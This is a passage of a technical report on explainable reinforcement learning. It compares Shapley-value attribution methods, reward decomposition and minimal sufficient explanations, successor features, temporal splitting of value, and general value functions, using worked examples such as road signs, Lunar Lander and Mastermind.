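The policy $\mu$ uses the probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ in state $s$ and the original policy in every other state. The agent in effect cannot see some features in state $s$, and the game measures how much reward it loses as a result.

The prediction game explains an estimate $\hat v^\pi(s)$ of the return, which may come from the agent's own network or from an observer:

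$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat v^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

In this game the missing information affects only the estimate, and the agent drives, plays or flies as usual.

### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a car that passes two junctions on the way to its destination to show how the games differ. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by a route of the same length, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the attempt.

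| Junction | Quantity explained | Nothing known | Arrow only | Distance only | Both | Arrow's attribution | Distance's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
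| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The car makes half its decisions at each junction, so with nothing known, the probability that it turns right is 0.5. Either part of the sign identifies the junction and therefore the turn, so the two parts share the 0.5 increase in probability equally. The sign at the first junction doesn't affect the return, which is 8 for either turn. At the second junction, a car that ignored the sign would get a return of 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4, so the sign adds 5 to the return.

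The predicted return starts from 8.5, the average over the two junctions. "10 miles" lowers the estimate because it means the car has further to go. The right arrow also lowers it, because the car sees a right arrow only at the first junction.

How the 5 points at the second junction are divided depends entirely on how we assume the agent acts when it sees only part of the sign. Beechey and colleagues imagine an Agent A that follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. For this agent the return stays at 4 when only the distance is known, so the arrow gets all 5 points and the distance gets 0. Their Agent B can also work out the turn from the distance, so each part of the sign gets 2.5. SVERL's averaging rule always gives Agent B's answer, because it relies on a record of how the car drives when it sees the whole sign, and both agents drive identically then.

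Other examples in the paper show that the three games can give very different attributions. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws. In one position, it must block a line or lose. The outcome game gives the highest attributions to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that didn't notice them might not block. The prediction game gives every square zero, because the expected result is a draw in every position, so no square helps to predict it.

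In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets a large positive attribution for behaviour and outcome because it narrows the possible codes to AB and BA. Its attribution for the prediction is strongly negative because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code, and the agent would have expected a better result.

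True information can have a negative attribution for the outcome. In one grid world, the best move from a certain square is north. An agent that knows neither of its coordinates moves north with probability 6/7 and earns 6.83 on average. If it knows only its $y$-coordinate, it might be on a neighbouring square where east is the right move, so it goes north with probability 2/3 and earns 6.5. If it knows $x$, it earns 7 whether or not it also knows $y$. The attributions are therefore about 0.33 for $x$ and −0.17 for $y$. The agent's policy in this square is optimal, so the negative attribution does not show that it misuses its $y$-coordinate.

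Shapley values are easy to over-interpret. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the $x$- and $y$-coordinates in a taxi game and discussed them as if they made sense. In the later paper, they correct the error and explain that they had focused on a few of the marginal contributions instead of the average over all of them. Atrey and colleagues found researchers telling similarly plausible stories about saliency maps.

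### Conditional and marginal averages

SVERL's rule is a conditional average, because it uses only states that match what is known. The main alternative is a marginal average, which keeps the known features as they are and fills in the unknown ones with values from randomly chosen states:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(s_C, S_{\bar C}, a)\right]$$

where $\bar C$ is the set of unknown features. This treats the known and unknown features as independent of each other. When they really are independent, the two averages agree.

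At the first junction, suppose the policy is a formula that uses only the arrow, as Agent A does. To compute the marginal average when only the distance is known, we keep "10 miles" and sample the arrow from the signs on the car's route. The sampled arrow points right half the time, so the probability of turning right is 0.5, the same as when nothing is known. The distance therefore gets a Shapley value of 0 and the arrow gets 0.5. The conditional average gave each of them 0.25, even though the formula never uses the distance.

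Beechey and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Najmi argued for marginal averages in 2020, as did Janzing and colleagues. They reasoned that a feature the model never uses should get zero credit, and only the marginal average guarantees this. With a conditional average, an unused feature can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses.

The drawback is that the car never meets a sign with a left arrow and "10 miles". Agent A would turn left there, but Agent B has no defined action, because its two cues disagree. In Lunar Lander, a marginal average might combine a great height with both legs touching the ground. A neural network will output something for such a state, but its training included nothing similar. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averages mainly for this reason, since a change in behaviour means little if it comes from a state that cannot occur. They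 add that a guaranteed zero is less useful than it seems, because neural networks usually use every input at least a little.

This last argument is weaker than the first. Even if the distance had a negligible effect on a network's output, the conditional average could still give it half the credit. The marginal result, which is zero for Agent A, is closer to what an engineer needs when checking whether the car will cope if someone vandalises the distance on a sign. The conditional result is the right one for finding which parts of the sign carry enough information to predict the car's turn, and the distance predicts it perfectly.

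Much of the earlier work used SHAP, a Python package that Beechey and colleagues describe as computing marginal averages. Several studies applied it to an agent's value estimates, which corresponds to the marginal version of the prediction game. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading the results as explanations of behaviour. In the noughts-and-crosses position, for example, a list of zeros would wrongly suggest that nothing on the board mattered to the move.

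### From one action to a preference

None of the three games directly explains why an agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$. Beechey and colleagues note, however, that the prediction game works in the same way for action values. Let $v_a(C)$ be the average of $\hat Q(S,a)$ over the states that match on $C$, and $v_b(C)$ the same average for $b$. The game for the preference is then

$$d(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(S,a) - \hat Q(S,b) \mid S_C = s_C\right] = v_a(C) - v_b(C)$$

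and the linearity axiom, with weights of 1 and −1, gives

$$\phi_i(d) = \phi_i(v_a) - \phi_i(v_b).$$

An analyst can therefore compute attributions once for each action and compare any two actions by subtracting their attributions, as long as both sets use the same averaging rule. The table does this for the falling lander from the start of this report, using attributions invented to produce the totals given there for the two actions.

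| | Speed | Height | Rotation | Everything else | Average with nothing known | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire main engine | −5 | +6 | +1 | +2 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Do nothing | −16 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| Preference | +11 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −1.5 | 12.5 |

The lander's speed lowers the value of firing the engine by 5 and the value of doing nothing by 16, which makes speed the strongest reason to prefer firing. If we explained only the value of firing, speed would appear as a reason against it.

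Explaining an action's probability is different from explaining why the agent prefers that action to one alternative. A greedy agent fires the engine with probability 1 whether the value of doing so exceeds that of the next action by 12.5 or 0.01, so the probability doesn't show the size of the preference. The probability also depends on the values of all the actions. A reading that lowers the value of firing the left engine can raise the probability of firing the main engine, but it contributes to the preference for the main engine over doing nothing only if it changes the value of one of those two actions.

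The subtraction can give large attributions even when the agent has no preference, as at the first junction. If the car's value estimates are accurate, turning right and turning left are both worth 8 there, so the preference is zero. At the second junction, turning right is worth 10 points less than turning left. The average preference for turning right over the two junctions is therefore −5, and the arrow and the distance at the first junction each get +2.5 for raising it from −5 to 0. These attributions correctly describe how the first junction differs from the average one, but the car turns right there only to break a tie. Readers of Shapley attributions for a preference therefore also need to see the starting average and the preference itself.

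### The cost, and how FastSVERL reduces it

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires an average over the agent's states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of features. Eight features have 256 subsets, 16 have 65,536 and 36 have about 69 billion. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as near the feasible limit. They still had to estimate the returns by simulation.

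Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the attributions. For behaviour it uses two networks. One learns the characteristic function. It receives a state in which a placeholder has replaced the features outside $C$, and training adjusts it to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid C)\right|^2$$

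over many states, actions and subsets. Several different states look identical once their other features are hidden, so the network cannot match the policy's output for all of them. Its squared error is lowest when it outputs their average, which is exactly the conditional average that SVERL needs. The placeholder causes no trouble here because this network, unlike the agent, sees it throughout training.

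The other network takes a complete state and an action and outputs an attribution $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature at once. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\right|^2$$

so that the attributions of the features in each subset add up, as nearly as possible, to what that subset achieves. If the subsets are sampled with the right weights and the attributions must also add up to the correct total, the best solution is the set of Shapley values. The network's raw outputs may miss the total slightly, so a final step spreads the shortfall equally over the features.

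The same design works for predictions. Outcomes are harder to explain, because every combination of a state and a subset defines a slightly different policy whose return has to be estimated. FastSVERL handles this by training a single value network that takes the state to be explained and the subset as additional inputs. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the networks for behaviour and predictions would reach the exact values under ideal training, but they have no such proof for the value network.

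They checked the accuracy of the outcome explanations in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact answers. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would mean that attributions were typically off by about 0.1, in a game where returns range from −2 to 1. That is accurate enough to find the main features but not to rank features with similar attributions. Errors in the characteristic function also carried over into the attributions. The largest version they could check had 15 features and more than 100,000 states, and there they could check only the explanations of behaviour and predictions.

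To see how the amount of training grows, they used grids with different numbers of dimensions and counted the training updates needed to reach a fixed error. Grids with more states needed more updates, but adding features without adding states made little difference. In much larger versions of Mastermind, the number of updates hardly changed. The two behaviour networks needed about 1.1 million and 0.73 million updates with 24 features, and about 1.2 million and 0.71 million with 36 features and at least 280 billion states.

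These large runs show that training stabilises, but not that the attributions are right, because nobody can compute the exact values for comparison. A low final error for the attribution network means only that it agrees with the other network, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek also looked at one board from the largest game. The three most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, had the most influence, and the empty rows had almost none. The researchers take this near-zero influence as a sign that the approximation respects the nullity axiom. But in the exact calculations for a smaller game, an empty row got a large attribution at the first move, because it showed that the game had just begun. Near-zero attributions are plausible for the empty rows on the later board, but a row being empty isn't enough to show that they are correct.

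Beechey and Şimşek also tested a shortcut that avoids training a characteristic network when explaining behaviour and predictions. Each training step picks a random past state that matches on the known features and uses the agent's output there in place of the average. The individual targets are noisier, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the shortcut halved total training time and was as accurate as training with exact characteristic values. It saved little time for outcomes, where most of the effort goes into estimating returns.

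The shortcut depends on finding past states that match exactly. Boards in Mastermind repeat, but a lander almost never has exactly the same speed twice. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are a problem for the whole approach, since stored experience covers them only sparsely. They suggest learning a model of the state distribution instead.

### Explaining an agent from old data

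FastSVERL needs states that the current policy visits. If running the agent is expensive or dangerous, the only data available may be what it recorded during training, when it behaved differently. Researchers call such data off-policy. Beechey and Şimşek reweight each recorded step by

$$\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that the agent was following at the time. Actions that the final policy would choose more often then count for more. An exact correction would compare how often the two policies visit each state, which is unknown, so the ratio of action probabilities is a rough substitute.

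In the small Mastermind game, reweighting reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. In a small grid world, using the raw weights was worse than not reweighting at all, while rescaling them to add up to 1 within each training batch gave the best results with old data. No weighting can make up for states that the final policy visits but that are missing from the old data.

It is also difficult to explain an agent that is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent. With one or two updates to these networks per agent update, the errors jumped when the agent's play suddenly improved, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. At the slower rates, explanations viewed during training would therefore be least reliable when the agent was changing most.

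### ReShap and agents with many actions

FastSVERL's tests used game boards with a few dozen features at most, but an Atari agent's input has 28,224 pixel values. Qian and colleagues' method, ReShap, handles this larger input by computing attributions for 16 numbers condensed from the screen. It extends an earlier method, SILVER, which handled only two actions, to games with 9 and 18 actions.

Qian and colleagues run a trained agent for 1,000 episodes, record its condensed states and actions, and compute Shapley values to show which of the 16 numbers in the condensed state matter. They then fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the agent's action from those numbers. The Shapley values help describe the result but are not used to fit the model.

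When an agent has many actions, the choice of output to explain is important. ReShap has one formula that averages action probabilities and another, for agents that always choose a single action in a given state, that averages the actions themselves. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier studies for averaging actions. If an agent chooses action 1 in half the matching states and action 3 in the other half, the average is 2. In Lunar Lander, actions 1 and 3 fire the left and right engines, but action 2 fires the main engine, which the agent did not choose in any of those states.

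ReShap's results show how poorly this can work. One of its simple models, linear regression, predicts the action's number directly and rounds the prediction to the nearest whole number. The table gives each simple model's score as a percentage of the original agent's, for agents trained with DQN and with another common algorithm, PPO.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
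|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

Agents trained with a third algorithm, A2C, repeated a single action throughout both Atari games, so copying them proved nothing.

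Logistic regression avoids the problem with action numbers because it gives each action its own score. But a model can earn a high return without faithfully copying the agent it is meant to explain. In Lunar Lander, the decision tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78% of states and earned less than half the agent's return. Logistic regression chose the same action in only 73% of states but earned almost twice the agent's return.

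The Shapley values are most informative in Lunar Lander, where Qian and colleagues used the eight physical readings instead of condensed pixels. They averaged the size of each feature's attributions, ignoring the sign. Averaging signed attributions would be useless, because Beechey and colleagues prove that with conditional averages they cancel out to exactly zero over the states an agent visits. Vertical speed had the largest average size for all three agents. For the Atari games, the same analysis ranks only the 16 unnamed numbers that the pixels were condensed into.

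## Splitting expected reward into named components

Shapley values divide a preference among the things an agent observes now. Reward decomposition divides it among the kinds of reward the agent expects later. This is possible because many reward functions are sums to begin with. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of the video game Dota 2, where the agent's reward had more than ten terms, including kills, deaths and net worth. Difficult robotics tasks often have rewards of this kind too, according to *SLAC* (2025), which describes a way of training real robots. An ordinary agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition, it receives each term separately and learns a separate action value for each:

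$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ is a reward component, such as fuel or landing, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of that component if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The agent still chooses the action with the highest sum of $Q_c(s,a)$ over all components.

Splitting reward into components began as a way to build agents. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex agent from simple subagents, each with its own reward. Every subagent reported its action values to a central arbitrator, which added them up and picked the action with the highest total. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues replaced the subagents with named types of reward and used the separate values as explanations. Juozapaitis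 and colleagues then worked out how to learn those values correctly.

### One policy for every component

Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r_c$ of each type and leads to state $s'$. The algorithm of Juozapaitis and colleagues, called decomposed reward Q-learning or drQ, first finds the next action that is best overall:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

It then updates every component using that same action, with a learning rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

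$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\right]$$

Adding these updates over all components gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the total. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) proves this equivalence when every component has access to the full state.

Each component could instead use its own best next action, replacing $Q_c(s',a^+)$ with $\max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* because separate values can be much easier to learn. Their agent, HRA, scored above human level at Ms. Pac-Man, but they acknowledged that the sum of the separate values generally doesn't lead to the best policy.

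In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent stands between two prizes, and taking either one ends the attempt. Say each prize is worth 10 points and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Taking the left prize now is worth 10. If the agent waits one step, the left-prize component predicts 9 points because its own best policy would take the left prize next, and the right-prize component likewise predicts 9. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 18, although the agent can never collect both prizes. The same comparison comes up at every step, so the agent waits forever. Under a single policy, waiting is worth 9, so the agent takes a prize at once.

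Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in HRA on a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall instead of moving up to collect it. The component values showed that this happened because HRA predicted about the same treasure for every action, but also predicted gold for every action that did not end the attempt. HRA calculated the gold values as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure values as if it would go for the treasure.

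The components' shared policy must also be the one the finished agent follows. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried evaluating every component under a policy that moves at random. Those values add up correctly, but they describe what would happen to an agent that moved at random. Sarsa, the algorithm Russell and Zimdars used, has a milder form of the same problem. It evaluates the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves, whereas the finished agent usually makes none. Reducing the exploration doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the rejected actions, and the agent has to try those actions to learn them.

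Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's component values converge to the correct values for the best policy, provided that the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. For larger tasks they use neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. On the small grid, where they could calculate the exact answers, the networks' errors fell almost to zero. In a larger task, the components could be wrong even if the total is right, because an overestimate of the landing reward can cancel an overestimate of the fuel penalty.

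drQ was once used only in games, but *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents it to wireless network engineers.

### Reward difference and minimal sufficient explanations

To explain why an agent prefers action $a$ to a contrast action $b$, Erwig and colleagues subtract the values one component at a time:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

The list of these differences, which add up exactly to the preference, is called a reward difference explanation (RDX). A positive entry is an advantage of $a$, and a negative entry is a disadvantage.

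Suppose a lander prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing, with these invented differences:

| Component | Difference |
|---|---|
| Landing | +5 |
| Leg contact | +3 |
| Distance to pad | +1 |
| Fuel | −4 |
| Tilt | −2 |

The advantages add up to 9 and the disadvantages to 6, so the preference is +3. Five entries are easy to read, but the Dota 2 agent would have more than ten. A minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, shortens the list. It is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If $d$ is the total size of the disadvantages, then

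$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c(s,a,b) > d$$

In the example, the disadvantages add up to $d = 6$. Landing alone gives an advantage of 5, which is too little. Landing and distance together give 6, which only equals $d$. Landing and leg contact give 8, so they are the minimal sufficient set. In general, one can find the set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$. If there are no disadvantages, the set is empty.

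Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set, $\text{MSX}^-$, to show why every advantage in the first set is needed. They remove the smallest advantage, leg contact, from the first set, which leaves only landing, worth 5 points. They then look for the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs landing. Fuel, at 4, is not enough, but fuel and tilt together come to 6. The complete explanation, which leaves out only distance, is that landing and leg contact outweigh fuel and tilt.

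Erwig and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where an agent collects fruit while avoiding lightning. They used nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, moving right had disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up, but three fruits together worth 0.22 outweighed them. Moving right had disadvantages of about 0.12 compared with moving left, and one fruit worth 0.14 outweighed them. Across all pairs of actions, one reward type was enough to outweigh the disadvantages in the vast majority of cases.

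Khan, Poupart and Black proposed an earlier version of the idea in 2009. Their method required an explanation to show that the chosen action beat every alternative at once, assuming the worst possible value for any reason left out. Both requirements make explanations longer. The pairwise version uses the disadvantages that the agent predicted instead of worst-case values.

The result depends on how the designer divides up the reward, and van Seijen and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to do that. If the lander's designer had combined leg contact (+3) and tilt (−2) into one component called "posture", its difference would be +1. The disadvantages would then total only 4, and landing alone would be sufficient to outweigh them. The agent would still prefer the same action by 3, but tilt would no longer appear in the explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues reduced this risk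 in their Lunar Lander experiment by splitting the shaping reward into four parts: angle, leg contact, distance and speed.

Subtraction can also hide a danger that the two actions share. If firing the engine and doing nothing both carry a 50% risk of a crash, the difference between their crash components may be close to zero. This correctly shows that crash risk contributes little to the preference, but an operator who sees only the differences could conclude that a crash is unlikely. The component values for each action would reveal the risk.

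### Successor features and a study of football

Reward components are measured in points, but often the designer calculates the points from something physical. In Lunar Lander, the fuel penalty for the main engine is 0.3 points for each frame of firing. The reward can then be written as a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as frames of firing, multiplied by a list of weights $w$:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

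The agent can learn the expected discounted total of each feature, called a successor feature:

$$\psi_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_i(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

The action value is the weighted sum of these totals, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$, so feature $i$ contributes $w_i\,[\psi_i^\pi(s,a) - \psi_i^\pi(s,b)]$ to the preference for $a$ over $b$. If fuel has a weight of −0.3, a fuel contribution of −4 means that the agent expects about 13 more discounted frames of engine fire after $a$ than after $b$. Reward decomposition is the case where the features are the reward components and every weight is 1. General value functions, which can predict outcomes that earn no reward, also allow non-linear combinations.

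*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the idea behind successor features to Dayan (1993). In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) used it to transfer what an agent learned under one reward function to another. If only the reward weights change, the agent can immediately multiply its old predictions by the new weights.

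The same property makes it possible to ask how a ranking depends on the weights. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, applied successor features to 95 matches from Japan's top football league. Their model values the possible moves of all 22 players ten times a second. It has three features, whose weights the researchers set by hand:

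- the value of a shot (weight 1.0)
- an adjustment for losing possession outside the attacking third without a shot (−0.5)
- whether the ball is in the attacking third of the pitch (0.2)

In one situation, the model's highest-valued move for a player was backward and to the right. When the researchers raised the third weight from 0.2 to 1.0 and changed nothing else, the highest-valued move became forward and to the right.

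Ide and colleagues warn that this is a sensitivity analysis of fixed predictions and doesn't show what a model trained with the new weights would recommend. The predictions assume that play continues as it did in the recorded matches. Suppose a forward run is predicted to lead to 4 more time steps with the ball in the attacking third, and a backward run to 2. Raising the weight on that feature favors the forward run. But players who cared more about the attacking third might follow the backward run with a quick attack that kept the ball there for 6 steps. The old prediction of 2 would then be wrong, and the new ranking might be too.

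The weights are also a poor guide to which features matter most. A shot earns the expected value of the possession at that spot, which is roughly the probability of scoring and so less than 1 point. Each time step with the ball in the attacking third earns 0.2 points, which adds up to 2 points a second. One second there therefore earns more than any shot, even though the weight is only a fifth as large. The feature that decided a move can be found by multiplying each weight by the difference in predicted totals.

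The study also compared its model with an earlier one that gives each move a single value. For attackers without the ball, the earlier model ranked running forward first in 99.21% of situations, while the new model ranked no action first in more than 17.63%. The models differ in their rewards, networks and training, so the researchers don't attribute the change to any one of these. More varied rankings aren't necessarily better, since picking at random among the nine options would put each first about 11% of the time. Under the new model, the average value of a team's actions had a correlation of 0.29 with the quality of its scoring chances over the season, compared with −0.37 under the earlier model. With only 20 teams, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

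### Splitting value over time

Components show what kind of reward an agent expects, but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the action value by time step instead. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the expected rewards are:

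| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.45 | +0.26 |

Both routes lead to 4 points, but the coins arrive sooner, so the discount reduces them less. The split by time shows this reason for the drone's choice, whereas a split by component would show coins at +3.52 and the chest at −3.26, which might suggest that the drone values coins more.

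For each action, the network outputs the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps and one total for everything later. Each output is trained to match the next state's output for one step sooner, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum did not produce the right parts. They retrained existing agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man with a separate target for each output, and the new agents' scores approached those of the originals.

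Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split by component and time together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \sum_k \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_k \text{ at step } h \mid s,a\right]$$

One test of this approach used a taxi that has to collect a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which wastes fuel. In one state, the taxi preferred driving south to driving east. South would probably lead to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. East would lead to the petrol station first. The risk of running out of fuel was similar for both, and south was better because the fares came earlier and the journey was shorter.

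The predictions in this small task were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 for the probability of each event. But the largest error in the predicted chance of a drop-off at a given step, averaged over ten runs, was 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for rejected ones. A contrastive explanation depends on predictions for both kinds of action, so an occasional one could be badly misleading.

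### Letting a language model split the reward

To use reward decomposition, a designer has to rewrite the reward function. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this. Their system answers questions in plain English about an agent that runs two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. The reward subtracts a penalty for each tank's deviation from its target level and a smaller penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps.

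The system uses five copies of a language model, usually GPT-4.1, each with a different role. A coordinator reads the question and chooses an explanation tool. If the question is about what the agent expects to achieve, a coder reads the program that computes the reward, rewrites it to return each term separately, and names the terms. If the new program crashes, a debugger suggests a correction and the coder tries again. An evaluator checks generated control rules against the user's request, and an explainer describes the resulting charts. When asked about the agent's aim at one moment, the system answered that the agent was first reducing the large error in the second tank and would then balance both tanks.

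The system splits the value by component and by time. It gets the numbers by simulating the most probable future and recording the rewards, which avoids retraining the agent. However, the result describes the simulated future and not the agent's own estimates, so it could hide an error in those estimates. Simulating only the most probable future also leaves out less likely accidents.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions, ten times each. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% when they did not. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, managed 88.7% and 85.0%. Most mistakes involved questions that more than one tool could have answered. (These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.)

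The researchers also had the system write alternative control rules, such as switching a pump on whenever the water is too low. It sometimes wrote code that crashed or did not follow the request, and without the debugger it often repeated the same error until it reached the limit of ten attempts. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures.

Neither test measures how well the system splits rewards, and Kim and colleagues demonstrate the splitting only by example. Part of it would be simple to check, because the new terms must add up to the original reward at every step. But this check wouldn't catch a misleading name or two terms that the model should have kept separate.

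### Where there is nothing to split

These component methods need a reward that is a sum of meaningful terms. A reward that multiplies speed by safety can't be split into an amount for each. In chess, the reward may be a single number for winning or losing at the end, so the RDX has one entry, which is the preference itself. If draws are impossible, counting wins and losses separately adds no information, because the chance of one determines the chance of the other. Splitting the reward by time would show only how soon the agent expects the game to end.

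Even with a divisible reward, a component shows how much the agent values a consequence but not what it expects to happen. If a safe landing earns 100 points and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a difference of about +5 in the landing component could mean that the chance of landing safely is 5 percentage points higher and the landing is imminent, or that the lander is certain to land safely either way but will do so after 50 steps instead of 59. The components also omit anything outside the reward. If one route takes the lander over a crater and the reward has no term for craters, no component will show this, even if the operator cares about it more than about fuel.

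## Building action values from predicted features of the future

The agent must predict features that are not part of the reward, such as a crater, for an explanation to refer to them. These predictions explain a preference only if the agent computes its action values from them, as the embedded self-prediction model of Lin and colleagues does.

### General value functions

A general value function, or GVF, predicts how much of an outcome feature will accumulate if the agent takes a given action and then follows a given policy. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced GVFs as a way for robots to store knowledge about the world. An action value counts only reward, but a GVF lets the designer choose the policy, the quantity to add up at each step, when to stop adding, and an amount to add at the end. For example, in a game that rewards only winning, a GVF that adds 1 for every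 move predicts how many more moves the game will last.

A GVF can be tested by comparing its predictions with what happens. Sutton and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to predict how many time steps one of its spinning wheels would take to stop. Its predictions adjusted when they moved the robot from carpet to hanging in the air, and again when they moved it to a wooden floor.

Work on explanation usually uses a simpler version with a constant discount factor. If $F(s,a)$ is the list of outcome features for one step, the GVFs satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines each prediction in terms of the next one:

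$$Q_F^\pi(s,a) = F(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, Q_F^\pi(s',\pi(s'))$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Successor features satisfy the same equation because they are GVFs whose weighted sum gives the action value.

Suppose the only feature is main-engine use, which equals 1 in every frame of firing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If a lander fires now, it can coast the rest of the way down, so the GVF for firing is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$. If it does nothing now, its policy will fire the engine for either the next two frames or the next four, with equal probability. Seen from the next state, two frames count as $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and four frames as $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44$. The GVF for doing nothing is therefore

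$$0 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 3.44) \approx 2.4.$$

Doing nothing saves a frame of fuel now but costs 1.4 more discounted frames overall.

People often refer to the future when they explain what an agent is doing. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) collected 240 explanations that people wrote after watching agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. Most mentioned a later action that depended on the current one.

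### Predictions made beside the agent

Sutton and colleagues largely left open how an agent should use its GVFs. One could train GVFs alongside an already trained agent and compare their predictions for two actions. Lin and colleagues object that this comparison cannot show why the agent prefers one action to the other, because the agent may not use those predictions.

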